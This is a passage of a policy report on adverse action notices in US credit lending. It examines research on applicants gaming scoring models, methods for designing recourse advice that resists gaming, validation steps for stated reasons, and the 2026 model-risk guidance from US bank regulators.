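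People who had to guess the formula moved in the wrong direction more often than the right one, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence. That fits the earlier calculation, in which knowing the goal helped little without knowing the amounts. The income result is as important as the 23%, because income is the closest of these traits to what a lender cares about, and there the error rose by only about 4%, well within the range of chance. Some of the other traits, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, are probably much easier to imitate.

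Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so nearly everything the participants did was gaming. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would choose improvement if they could do either. It probably also made gaming easier than it would be for most borrowers. According to an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), participants discussed ways of changing their phone behaviour when they enrolled, because the researchers wanted to imitate what people would discover over time. The average payouts were similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan of the period, about $4.80, but participants, unlike borrowers, didn't have to repay the money.

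#### Can people use an explanation?

The best-response formula assumes that applicants can calculate their best response. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this in September 2024 with 100 people in the United States, recruited through the survey site Prolific. Each participant advised a family member on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed the true weight of each feature. The simpler version had two features, a résumé that started at 40 points out of 100 and a cover letter that started at 60. The first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and further hours added 1 each. Other participants had four features, and the weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

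| Version | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

Of the 100 participants, 59 chose badly, including 42 of the 48 who had unequal weights. The usual mistake was to spread the hours too evenly. With four features of unequal weight, participants gave the most important one about four hours too few, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important one, which should have received none. Some also favoured whichever feature had the lower starting score, even when its weight was no higher. An applicant who reads a notice might work on what looks worst in her file instead of what would move the score most.

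These participants had much better information than any adverse action notice contains, and most still couldn't use it well when the weights differed. But the task was hypothetical, took about five and a half minutes and had no stakes. A real mortgage applicant has months to think and can pay a professional for help.

The lender can lose out too when applicants misjudge the weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues show with simulated applicants that a lender can do worse in this case than when applicants respond perfectly. This happens when many good applicants stop just short of the threshold while bad ones still get past it.

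### Do notices themselves cause gaming?

None of this evidence measures what people do after receiving an adverse action notice. The Kenyan experiment comes closest, but neither of its two groups matches a refused borrower. The notice names the features that counted against her, so she knows more than the participants who learned only the trait, but much less than those who saw a formula and sliders. The harm from an ordinary notice could fall anywhere between the results for these two groups, and the experiment doesn't show where.

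Notices may have only a small effect on gaming. They arrive after the decision, give no weights, and often list factors that any guide to credit scores also lists. Many people who pay to be added to a stranger's credit card probably knew that old accounts help before a lender told them. But an applicant can learn from a notice which of the dozen familiar factors to work on in her own case, at a moment when she badly wants a different decision.

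Lenders could use their own records to check whether applicants game the stated reasons. They could compare applicants whose notice listed "too few established accounts" as its last reason with similar applicants for whom that reason narrowly missed the list. If the first group later has more new authorised-user accounts, the notice probably caused the difference. To judge whether this was gaming, the lender needs repayment data, which it will have only for applicants it later approves. If those who added accounts repay no more often than their old scores predicted, the accounts raised their scores without making them more likely to repay.

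## Testing and designing reasons to resist gaming

A lender's own records can show whether applicants game its reasons, but by then it has already made the loans. It can estimate the risk earlier by simulating how refused applicants would respond. A pre-release test that draws on work in law, economics and computer science could have four steps:

1. For each reason that might appear on a notice, list the features behind it and the ways people could change them.
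2. Rate each change by its cost, how easily the lender can verify it, and whether it affects repayment.
3. Simulate the responses of refused applicants, under several assumptions about their costs and knowledge.
4. Score the changed records, and compare the approvals gained with the repayment gained.

The ratings in step 2 mostly follow *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019). Lenders can't observe future repayment, so they rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins such as the number of old accounts. Cofone and Strandburg ask how closely a proxy tracks what the decision maker cares about, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision. Verification needs a separate rating because checking documents such as payslips can expose lies about income, but it can't show whether a real change is informative about repayment.

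Because the same feature can allow both gaming and improvement, the ratings apply to changes, not features. They might look like this:

| Stated reason | Possible change | Cost | Can the lender verify it? | Effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few established accounts | Pay to join a stranger's card | Low | Partly | Probably none |
| Credit usage too high | Get a bigger limit | Low | Yes, but the change is real | Probably small |
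| Credit usage too high | Pay off debt | High | Yes | Probably good |
| Income too low | Overstate income | Low | Yes, with payslips | None |

For the last step, let *p* be the chance of repayment that the model predicts and *q* the true chance. Asterisks mark values after the applicant has responded. Over all the applicants who respond, the two gains are

$$\text{predicted gain}=\sum_i\bigl(p_i^{*}-p_i\bigr),\qquad \text{real gain}=\sum_i\bigl(q_i^{*}-q_i\bigr)$$

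Suppose 1,000 refused applicants score 8, like the woman who considered borrowing old accounts, but their costs differ. The best choice for 300 of them is to borrow two accounts, the best choice for 100 is to improve their payment record, and the other 600 do nothing. As before, people who score 8 repay 82% of the time and people who score 10 repay 90%.

| Response | Approvals gained | Predicted gain in repayments | Real gain in repayments |
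|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow two accounts | 300 | 24 | 0 |
| Improve payment record | 100 | 8 | 8 |

The model predicts that 270 of the 300 account borrowers will repay, but only 246 will. If the lender needs 88% of them (264) to repay to break even, it loses money. If the borrowers were mostly reliable people with short credit histories, 95% of them might repay, and the lender would profit even though the real gain was still zero. So the lender should also compare the newly approved borrowers' repayment rate with its break-even rate.

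The real gain is by far the hardest number to estimate. A lender that used its own scoring model to estimate it would always find that gaming was harmless, because the model gives everyone with the same record the same chance of repaying. The lender could get better evidence by raising the credit limits of randomly chosen customers and checking whether they become more likely to repay. Without such evidence, it can run the simulation twice, once assuming a doubtful change has no effect on repayment and once assuming it has the full predicted effect.

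### When following advice stops working

If the lender retrains its model on people who followed its advice, gaming can hurt applicants too. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree in software engineering or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A rejected candidate could therefore earn a degree or make regular commits (saved changes to code). The degree would teach her a lot about programming, but she could instead install a tool that makes commits automatically every day. If many candidates did this, the next model would learn that commits no longer indicate skill, and would reject people who had followed the company's advice.

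Suppose the company interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Of 100 candidates with busy GitHub records and no degree, 80 are qualified. Then 150 rejected candidates, 30 of them qualified, automate their commits to get the same record. In the combined data, 110 of 250 are qualified, or 44%, so the retrained model rejects everyone with that record, including the 80 qualified programmers who did not automate their commits.

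Advice has *performative validity* if it survives this kind of retraining. Let *L̂*(*x*) be 1 if the original model accepts record *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *L̂*<sup>m</sup> be the decision of the best possible model retrained on a mixture of the original applicants and people who followed the advice, with the same threshold. The requirement is

$$\hat L^{m}(x)\ \ge\ \hat L(x)$$

for every record *x* in question and for every possible mixture. Anyone the old model would have accepted must still be accepted, however many people act on the advice.

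König and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the advice, each of which looks for the cheapest change that meets a condition:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Counterfactual explanation:}\quad &\arg\min_{x'}\,c(x,x') &&\text{subject to } \hat L(x')=1\\
\text{Causal recourse:}\quad &\arg\min_{a}\,c(x,a) &&\text{subject to } P\bigl(\hat L(X^{p})=1\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a)\bigr)\ge t_r\\
\text{Improvement-focused recourse:}\quad &\arg\min_{a}\,c(x,a) &&\text{subject to } P\bigl(L^{p}=1\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a)\bigr)\ge t_r
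\end{aligned}$$

Here *c* is the cost, do(*a*) means that the person carries out action *a*, and *t*<sub>r</sub> is the required chance of success. *X*<sup>p</sup> is the person's record afterwards, and *L*<sup>p</sup> is 1 if they are then truly qualified. A counterfactual explanation gives the lowest-cost record that would pass. Causal recourse gives the lowest-cost action that would probably lead to a pass, including through indirect effects, such as higher savings after a rise in income. Improvement-focused recourse gives the lowest-cost action that would probably make the person qualified. For the applicant with a score of 8, the first two would recommend borrowing two accounts at a cost of 2, and the third would recommend a better payment record at a cost of 3.

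The main theorem separates causes of the outcome from its effects. If the outcome is programming skill, for example, a degree is a cause and GitHub activity is an effect. If no unmeasured factor confounds these relationships, advice can be performatively invalid only if it recommends changing an effect, or if an effect influences who gets advice or what the advice is. In both cases, learning that someone followed the advice may reveal something about their qualifications that their new record doesn't.

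Even advice to earn a degree can fail. In one of König and colleagues' examples, half of the candidates have a degree. All of these have busy GitHub records, and 55% are qualified. Among candidates without a degree, the 45% who are qualified have busy records and the rest don't. The company rejects only those with neither a degree nor a busy record. If these people all earn degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified, because they tend to lack autonomy, a trait that the model can't observe. Their GitHub records also become busy, so the records no longer reveal this weakness. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of people with degrees are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

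Advice that changes only causes of the outcome is safe under some further conditions. One is that the unmeasured influences take new values each time, as with a psychiatric patient whose risk on a given day depends partly on the weather.

König and colleagues then tested the three methods in five simulated settings and one based on real college grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect. They made the effect easier to change than the cause, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing the effect. They retrained each model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for these people fell by nearly 80% under both methods. Under improvement-focused recourse, it stayed the same in all six settings.

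This is good evidence that retraining can undo advice to change an effect, but the costs guaranteed that the two losing methods would give such advice. A lender would also need a causal model to use improvement-focused recourse, and few have one they could defend. Even in the college setting, the researchers had to assume a causal graph and linear relationships.

### Training with the responses in mind

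Instead of waiting for applicants to respond, a lender could include their responses in the training of the model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study this with a linear scoring model and a network of causal links between the features and the outcome. An action *a* changes the features by *G*<sub>x</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*a* and the true outcome by *G*<sub>y</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*a*, where the two matrices add up all the direct and knock-on effects. Each applicant weighs the gain in score against a cost that rises with the square of the effort. The best action is then

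$$a^{*}=\frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x\,w$$

where *w* contains the model's weights, *C* the costs, and *κ* sets how strongly people respond. If there are no knock-on effects and each feature has its own separate cost, halving a feature's weight halves the effort people put into changing it. The applicant's own record does not appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice. Adverse action notices, by contrast, list different reasons for different people.

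Training then goes round in a loop:

1. Start with a set of weights and calculate how applicants would respond.
2. Change their features and outcomes accordingly.
3. Fit a new model to the changed data.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

The final model is *stable*, meaning that the lender has no reason to change it after applicants respond to it. It isn't necessarily the best model, but in these experiments it came close.

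Avasarala and colleagues ran the loop on partly simulated loan applications with seven features and on the Taiwanese credit card data, which they condensed to six features. On the loan data, the loop settled quickly when people responded weakly but did not settle when *κ* was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. The mathematical guarantee covers only values of *κ* below about 0.00000001, so a lender would have to run the loop to see whether it settles. The stable models made smaller errors than models trained without accounting for these responses, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly.

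The outcomes in the Taiwanese experiment were scores from a logistic regression, not observed repayments, and Avasarala and colleagues estimated the strength of the causal links from the same data. The experiment shows that the loop can work when the causal model is right, but not that real borrowers would repay more.

### When the threshold moves

Advice can also fail even when the scoring model never changes. A lender that can fund only 40 of its 100 applicants will approve the 40 with the highest scores. If the other 60 all raise their scores to the old threshold, the lender can still fund only 40.

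Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this on four real datasets and two synthetic ones. Advice to reach the old threshold required effort but barely increased the share of refused applicants who were later accepted. Higher targets worked better but required more effort. On US census data, where the task was to predict income, Jabbari raised the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 units. With targets tailored to each person, the share of initially refused people who were later accepted rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, while average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same target achieved about the same acceptance rate with an average effort of only 0.61.

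The benefits were also uneven between men and women. In another income dataset, the tailored method recommended action to about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women. It raised the acceptance rate by 23 percentage points for initially refused men and by 11 for initially refused women. Because the number of places was fixed, everyone who gained a place took it from someone else.

This matters most for lenders with a fixed lending budget and employers with a fixed number of interviews. A lender that approves everyone below a set level of risk has less reason to move its threshold when more people qualify. But any organisation that tells applicants "this score would have been enough" should know whether it will still be enough when they reapply.

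### Choosing which advice to give

A lender that gives advice in addition to the required reasons can choose which targets to offer. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez let the lender pick a limited number of records that it would approve, and show one of them to each refused applicant. The lender wants to maximise

$$u=\mathbb E\bigl[\pi(x)\,\bigl(P(y=1\mid x)-\gamma\bigr)\bigr]$$

where *π*(*x*) is 1 if it approves record *x*, *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*) is the chance of repayment, and *γ* is the break-even rate. The average is over applicants' records after they have responded. From the targets that would be worth the applicant's effort, the lender shows her the one with the highest chance of repayment, even if another would cost her less.

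Finding the best set of targets is computationally intractable in general. A simple method adds one target at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, and is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. On data from LendingClub and from the Taiwanese card accounts, this method earned the lender more than showing people the targets that were easiest to reach. On the card data, though, most refused people didn't improve unless the lender chose its approval rule and its targets together.

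Troublingly, that joint method can refuse someone who would already be a profitable customer because she could reach an even better record. The lender also earns more partly because the method steers applicants away from easier options, and this advantage might not last once applicants compare the targets they were given. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested this by sometimes showing applicants a second target meant for somebody else, and found that the lender kept a significant advantage even when this happened often.

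A bigger weakness is that the method assumes nobody games. It would give two borrowed accounts the same value as a better payment record, because both lead to a score of 10. A lender would first have to remove the targets that applicants can game, using something like the pre-release test.

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, look at advice from the applicant's side. They call a response *non-harmful* if it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing, once they have paid the cost. Explanations that approximate the model can fail this test by exaggerating what a change would achieve. If *s* is the real score, with higher being better, and *ŝ* is the score that the explanation suggests, a safe explanation must satisfy

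$$\hat s(x')-\hat s(x)\ \le\ s(x')-s(x)$$

for every record *x*′ that would raise the real score. Otherwise, someone could pay more for the change than it turns out to be worth.

Vo and colleagues tried several explanations on 100 simulated people who could each change one feature. LIME's straight-line approximations led 95% of them to make themselves worse off, and a curved approximation led 49% to do so. When the explanation instead recommended a specific change and gave its exact result, nobody ended up worse off, even when the researchers chose the changes at random, because people could turn down any change that would hurt them.

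But the guarantee protects only applicants and not lenders, so even advice to borrow two old accounts would count as non-harmful. It also assumes that an applicant who reapplies will still get the promised result, but retraining or competition can prevent this. The lender could honour the stated target for a fixed period, such as six months, but it would then bear the cost of any gaming during that time.

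### What the other defences cost

The most direct defence is to drop gameable features from the model. Kühne and colleagues suggest keeping the causes of the outcome and the effects that people can't manipulate, and dropping the effects that people can manipulate, along with anything those effects influence. In simulations, a model that used every feature did best while manipulation was mild, but its errors rose sharply as manipulation increased. Errors stayed much steadier in models restricted to the safer features. A lender that drops a useful feature therefore loses some accuracy immediately, in return for protection it may never need. Kühne and colleagues also show that dropping a feature can be a mistake when it carries a lot of information and manipulation affects it only weakly.

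Even a true cause of repayment can be unsafe if people can lie about it. Income is an obvious example, and the remedy is to verify it. Checks don't have to catch everyone to deter applicants. In the example with borrowed accounts, the loan is worth 2.5 and two accounts cost 2. If the lender's checks catch bought accounts with probability *v*, the applicant's expected gain is 2.5(1 − *v*) − 2, which is negative once the lender catches more than one in five. Checks also create delays and paperwork for honest people, such as a student on a parent's card. Verification can't stop applicants from gaming the model with a bigger credit limit, because the bigger limit really exists.

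Assessing people repeatedly can make honest effort more attractive. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) compares the cost of improving, *c*<sup>+</sup>, with the cost of gaming, *c*<sup>−</sup>, for each unit of change. It proves that nobody will choose to improve, whatever rule the organisation uses, if

$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^{+}>c^{-}$$

Here *β* is how much people care about later assessments and *γ* is how much of an improvement lasts until then, both between 0 and 1. In the running example, each point of score costs 1.5 through better payments and 1 through borrowed accounts, so nobody improves their payments for a single assessment. If *βγ* is 0.5, the effective cost of improving falls to 0.75 per point, and rewarding honest effort becomes possible. This would help less if borrowed accounts also stayed on the file without further payment.

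#### Raising the threshold

Lenders can also set a higher threshold to allow for gaming. If the lender in the example moves its threshold from 10 to 11, the applicant with a score of 8 needs three borrowed accounts, which cost 3. That is more than the loan is worth to her, so she gives up. But the higher threshold doesn't end gaming, because someone with a score of 9 can still borrow two accounts and get the loan. It also excludes an honest applicant with a score of 10.5, who now has to raise her payment index by a quarter of a point to pass. That costs her 0.75 if costs are proportional.

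Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the *social burden*. It is the average cost of getting accepted among people who deserve acceptance:

$$B(\tau)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\min_{x':\,f_\tau(x')=1}c(x,x')\ \Bigm|\ y=1\Bigr]$$

*τ* is the threshold, *f*<sub>τ</sub>(*x*′) = 1 means that record *x*′ passes, and *y* = 1 means that the person would repay. For a broad class of cost functions, Milli and colleagues prove that any threshold that makes the lender's decisions more accurate than the threshold that would be best if people didn't respond also increases this burden on people who would repay.

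The burden can fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point costs everyone the same, and found that raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. If changing a score also costs Black borrowers more, as lower wages might imply, the gap would probably be wider. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing the burden against the lender's accuracy, which usually means a smaller increase in the threshold. Where applicants learn to game only gradually, the lender could also raise the threshold gradually.

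### Secrecy and the duty to disclose

Keeping the model secret seems easier than any of these defences. Credit-scoring companies argue that people who knew how scores worked could hide risky behaviour, which would make the scores less accurate. The insurers AIG, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and State Farm kept their scoring models confidential when the US group Consumers Union sought them, by claiming that the models were trade secrets and that secrecy served the public interest. The Kenyan experiment gives the accuracy argument some support, since payment errors rose when participants saw the formula.

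Cofone and Strandburg reply that such claims are overblown. People can rarely falsify the data, so they have to change the behaviour behind it, and many features are too hard or expensive to change. Complex models are also hard to game because people can't easily tell which change would help. When people do respond, they may become better risks or correct a mistake in the model. They also argue that disclosure can be partial, and that a company worried about gaming can often build a model that is harder to game. The company may prefer secrecy because it is cheaper, even when this is worse for everyone else.

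Their argument is convincing for features such as a long record of on-time payments. It is weaker for old accounts, which people could buy cheaply and which may not make them more likely to repay. Secrecy wouldn't have done much to stop this, because anyone selling places on old cards already knew that old accounts raised scores. It is easier to defend keeping exact weights and thresholds secret than the names of the features, because honest applicants need the names to find errors.

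In a later article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a test for when organisations should have to disclose information despite concerns about gaming or trade secrets. They tie the duty to disclose to the quality of the decisions, and use patterns of errors and differences in outcomes between groups as evidence. Under this test, a lender that wrongly refused many reliable people from one group would find it harder to argue that secrecy was protecting good decisions.

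US lenders must list the principal reasons for a refusal, even one as easy to game as "too few established accounts", so they can't prevent gaming by keeping those reasons secret. Often the remedy is to change the model, and the lender has to do that before refusing anyone.

Dropping the feature would penalise people who have managed their own accounts well for decades. A narrower fix is to count only accounts for which the applicant owes the debt, plus any shared with a spouse that Regulation B requires the lender to consider. Being added to a stranger's card would then not raise the score. The notice could still accurately list "too few established accounts" as a reason. Some applicants might turn to the next-easiest change, such as asking for a bigger credit limit, so the lender would need to repeat the simulation with the revised model.

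## Who must approve the reasons, and on what evidence

Dropping or redefining a feature takes more work the later a lender does it. FinRegLab reports that a serious objection to a finished model can force major rework and delay the launch. Many banks therefore let the model's validators comment on the main design choices during development. This saves time, but validators who helped shape a design may find it harder to reject.

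### Seven steps to a decision

According to FinRegLab, large banks already use most of the steps below, in roughly this order. The last column is a suggestion, because neither federal law nor FinRegLab sets the point at which a lender must stop.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence they need | What should stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the explanation method, reference group and reason list | Developers, with compliance staff | Written grounds for each choice, a map from every feature to a reason, and pass marks for the later tests | A feature without a reason, or a choice nobody can justify |
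| 2. Generate sample notices | Developers | Refused applicants from data the model has not seen, including unusual files | Notices that a second person cannot reproduce |
| 3. Test the notices | People who did not build the model | The model, its data and code, and the developers' own results | A missed pass mark, or any error that would recur |
| 4. Review them for legality | Lawyers and compliance staff | The notices, the test results and the source of each item of data | A missing principal reason, or one too vague to check |
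| 5. Try the wording on consumers | Staff or outside researchers | Readers' accounts of what each reason means and what they would do | Many readers drawing a false and harmful conclusion |
| 6. Record limits and results | Validators | Everything above, including failed tests | A known fault that nobody has the job of fixing |
| 7. Approve, send back or refuse | A senior manager or committee that does not depend on the launch | The full record | Any unresolved problem from the earlier steps |

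Pass marks, like the choice of measures, belong in the first step, before anyone has seen the results.

Developers usually settle on the scoring model before they build the notices, since a change to the model can alter every attribution. But if nobody can word a reason accurately, the developers may have to go back and constrain or remove a feature, and FinRegLab notes that such a change triggers a further review of the model.

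Software changes can also alter the reasons. Many machine-learning tools are open-source programs that depend on one another, and an update to one can shift the model's outputs. At some banks, technical staff rewrite the feature calculations for the system that handles real applications. Developers should therefore save the exact software versions, random seed and reference group along with the model. Before launch, someone should run the sample applicants through the live system and check that it produces the same notices.

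#### How many notices to test

The size of the test limits what a pass can mean. Suppose validators check 300 randomly chosen notices and find no false reasons. The highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05$$

which gives a *p* of about 1%. A lender that refuses 200,000 people a year could pass this test and still send up to 2,000 wrong notices.

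Random samples are also poor at catching errors in rare reasons. If "too little recent card use" appears on one notice in 500, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of missing it. Validators should draw a minimum number of notices for every reason on the list, then add a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. They should also include notices to applicants refused by a fixed rule or a loan officer, because a lender can test its scoring model perfectly and still send false reasons for decisions the model didn't make.

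Validators need the tests of faithfulness, data and gaming described earlier. Some banks have automated part of this work with systems that check how accurate the explanation tool is for each new model. A few require a separate formal validation of the choice of explanation tool, which seems sensible because a tool that works well on one kind of model can fail on another.

#### What lawyers and consumers can add

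A validator can confirm that rental history lowered a score without knowing whether the lender may use that history or what else the lender must disclose. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the rights of someone refused after a review of their rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. Lawyers therefore need to see both the source of the data and the wording of the notice. They should also see the results for features that may stand in for race or another protected characteristic.

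Consumer testing of notices is the step lenders are most likely to skip. FinRegLab found that it appears to be relatively rare, although some lenders work hard on clarity, partly to reduce complaints. Regulation B's list of sample reasons offers little help because it is decades old, short and very general. Some lenders have asked the CFPB to expand it, while others fear that a standard list would discourage them from using new data.

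In a simple test, participants would each read a fictional credit file and a notice, then say what counted against the applicant, what in the file they would check for errors, and what they would do next. The lender could compare "high credit utilisation" with "You are using too much of your available credit", a plainer version that FinRegLab quotes. It could also compare "unacceptable debt-to-income ratio" with a reason that says whether high debt or low income was the main problem. Different participants should see different versions, so that nobody learns the answer from the first one.

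The most useful cases are accurate reasons that readers may misunderstand. One example is the woman who barely uses her cards, whose file lists "credit usage" as a reason. If most readers conclude that she should use them even less, the wording has failed, even though the lawyers can accept it. Any new wording should go back to the lawyers and validators, because a clearer sentence can easily make a claim that the model doesn't support.

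#### Sending a model back

A lender can launch a new model in a limited way, for example as a "second look" model that scores only the people the existing model has refused. It can approve some of them, but it can't turn down anyone the existing model has accepted.

Lenders disagree about which reasons to give someone whom both models refuse. According to FinRegLab, many list only the first model's reasons, while others list the second model's because it had the last chance to approve the applicant. Passing either model would have been enough, so a list from only one omits a way the applicant could have been approved. Lenders could combine the two lists, but this is so complicated that they rarely do. A second-look launch lowers the risk of wrongful refusals, but the reasons still need testing, and the committee should decide which model the notice will explain before approving the launch.

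### What US bank regulators ask for

Most of this process is voluntary, even for banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced guidance from 2011 that had shaped how banks validate models.

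The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A reviewer who finds that the model's stated reasons are false but can't delay the launch lacks that standing.

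Validation has three parts: checking the model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it in use. Comparing outputs with later events works well for predicted defaults, because the bank eventually learns who repaid, but no later event reveals the true reason for a refusal. To check stated reasons, validators therefore have to rely on the design and on tests such as perturbation.

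The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need, if it tells the relevant people about the model's limits and adds controls. This exception is poorly suited to stated reasons. A bank can reduce its losses from an untested model by making fewer loans with it, but it still owes accurate reasons to every applicant it refuses in the meantime.

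#### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to write letters must therefore rely on its general risk controls.

Another exclusion could matter more to ordinary notices. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A credit score fits this definition, and a Shapley calculation probably does too. But the definition excludes fixed rules that have no such theory behind them, so it seems to leave out the table that turns a large attribution for card use into "credit usage too high". This last step can introduce errors, so a bank should test the table whether or not it counts as a model.

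The definition of model risk is also narrower. The 2011 guidance, as FinRegLab quotes it, referred to "adverse consequences" of wrong or misused model outputs, while the new text refers to adverse *financial* consequences. Under a literal reading, a false reason that misleads an applicant counts only if it also costs money, for instance through a lawsuit. But the guidance generally treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, which is a good argument for reviewing the explanation method thoroughly.

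The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance. The new guidance sets out general principles and has no section on credit scoring or adverse action notices.

#### Who has to follow it

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may also need it if their models are complex or widely used. Under the 2011 guidance, the figure was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Orrick.

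The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the largest banks, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is more qualified, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A footnote in the guidance says that regulators may still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

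An examiner therefore can't fault a bank just for not following the guidance when it validated its notices, but can act if those notices break Regulation B. The bank's legal duty is unchanged, but it is under less pressure to find errors before applicants receive the notices.

#### The case for flexibility

The regulators argue that a practice that suits one bank may be wrong for another, and that the effort spent on a model should match its importance. For example, a rule that made every bank validate every model once a year could take experts away from a credit model to recheck a minor forecasting tool. Orrick reports that industry feedback and OCC comments suggested people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

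The new text also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on the bank's organisational structure. The 2011 guidance discussed separate reporting lines, pay and validators' authority to challenge developers in detail. A small lender can reasonably welcome this change, because it may have only two people who understand the model, and a careful colleague can do a better job than a remote department that just completes a checklist. But independence matters most when the findings are unwelcome, because a validator whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to overlook a false notice, however skilled they are.

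Flexibility is easier to defend for predictions of default than for stated reasons. A bank loses money if its predictions are poor, so it has its own motive to test them. A false but plausible reason costs the bank almost nothing, and the applicant usually can't detect it. A minimum standard would therefore do the most good for stated reasons, and it could be short. Regulators could require lenders to test each stated reason before launch and keep the results, without telling them which explanation method to use.

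#### From April to November

In April, the three regulators promised to issue a request for information soon on managing model risk and on how banks use AI, including the kinds of AI that the guidance leaves out. They don't appear to have published it by early December. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many of the problems of AI for themselves.

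Meanwhile, bank supervisors had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a list of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

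Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in July for lighter supervision of low-risk uses, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. She also said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology. Refusing people credit is hard to describe as low-risk, so her call for lighter supervision doesn't necessarily support lighter checks on notices.

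On 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised worries about AI that covered trading, cybersecurity and the protection of consumers and investors (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Two days later, PYMNTS reported the Federal Reserve's warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. This matters for approval because a reason such as "length of employment" can be faithful to the model and still conceal a proxy.

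The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senator was mainly concerned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. OCC (2026) covers credit decisions, among other uses. According to a footnote, it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest. The framework sorts uses by their possible consequences rather than their technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a language model that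 writes refusal letters deserves more scrutiny than one that drafts memos, because applicants act on the letters.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by another law firm, highlights the framework's point that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations but may make an outcome harder to explain or a violation harder to detect. The framework also suggests that someone should have the authority to approve a system at important points in its life cycle. But it doesn't set expectations for banks either, so a bank that uses a language model to write its letters can now consult two documents but still has no standard it must meet.

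#### A different emphasis abroad

The Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors from within the Bank for International Settlements, observed in its September 2025 paper *Managing explanations* that few supervisors' guidelines on models explicitly address explainability. It warned that common techniques, including Shapley values, can be unstable or misleading. It also suggested that supervisors could accept a hard-to-explain model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly.

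That trade-off may be reasonable for a model that detects fraud or forecasts losses. A US lender can't make it for adverse action notices, because the stated reasons must be accurate however well the model predicts. The lender could use the model that is harder to explain to approve people, as in a second-look programme, and keep a more explainable one for refusals.

### Who checks the checker?

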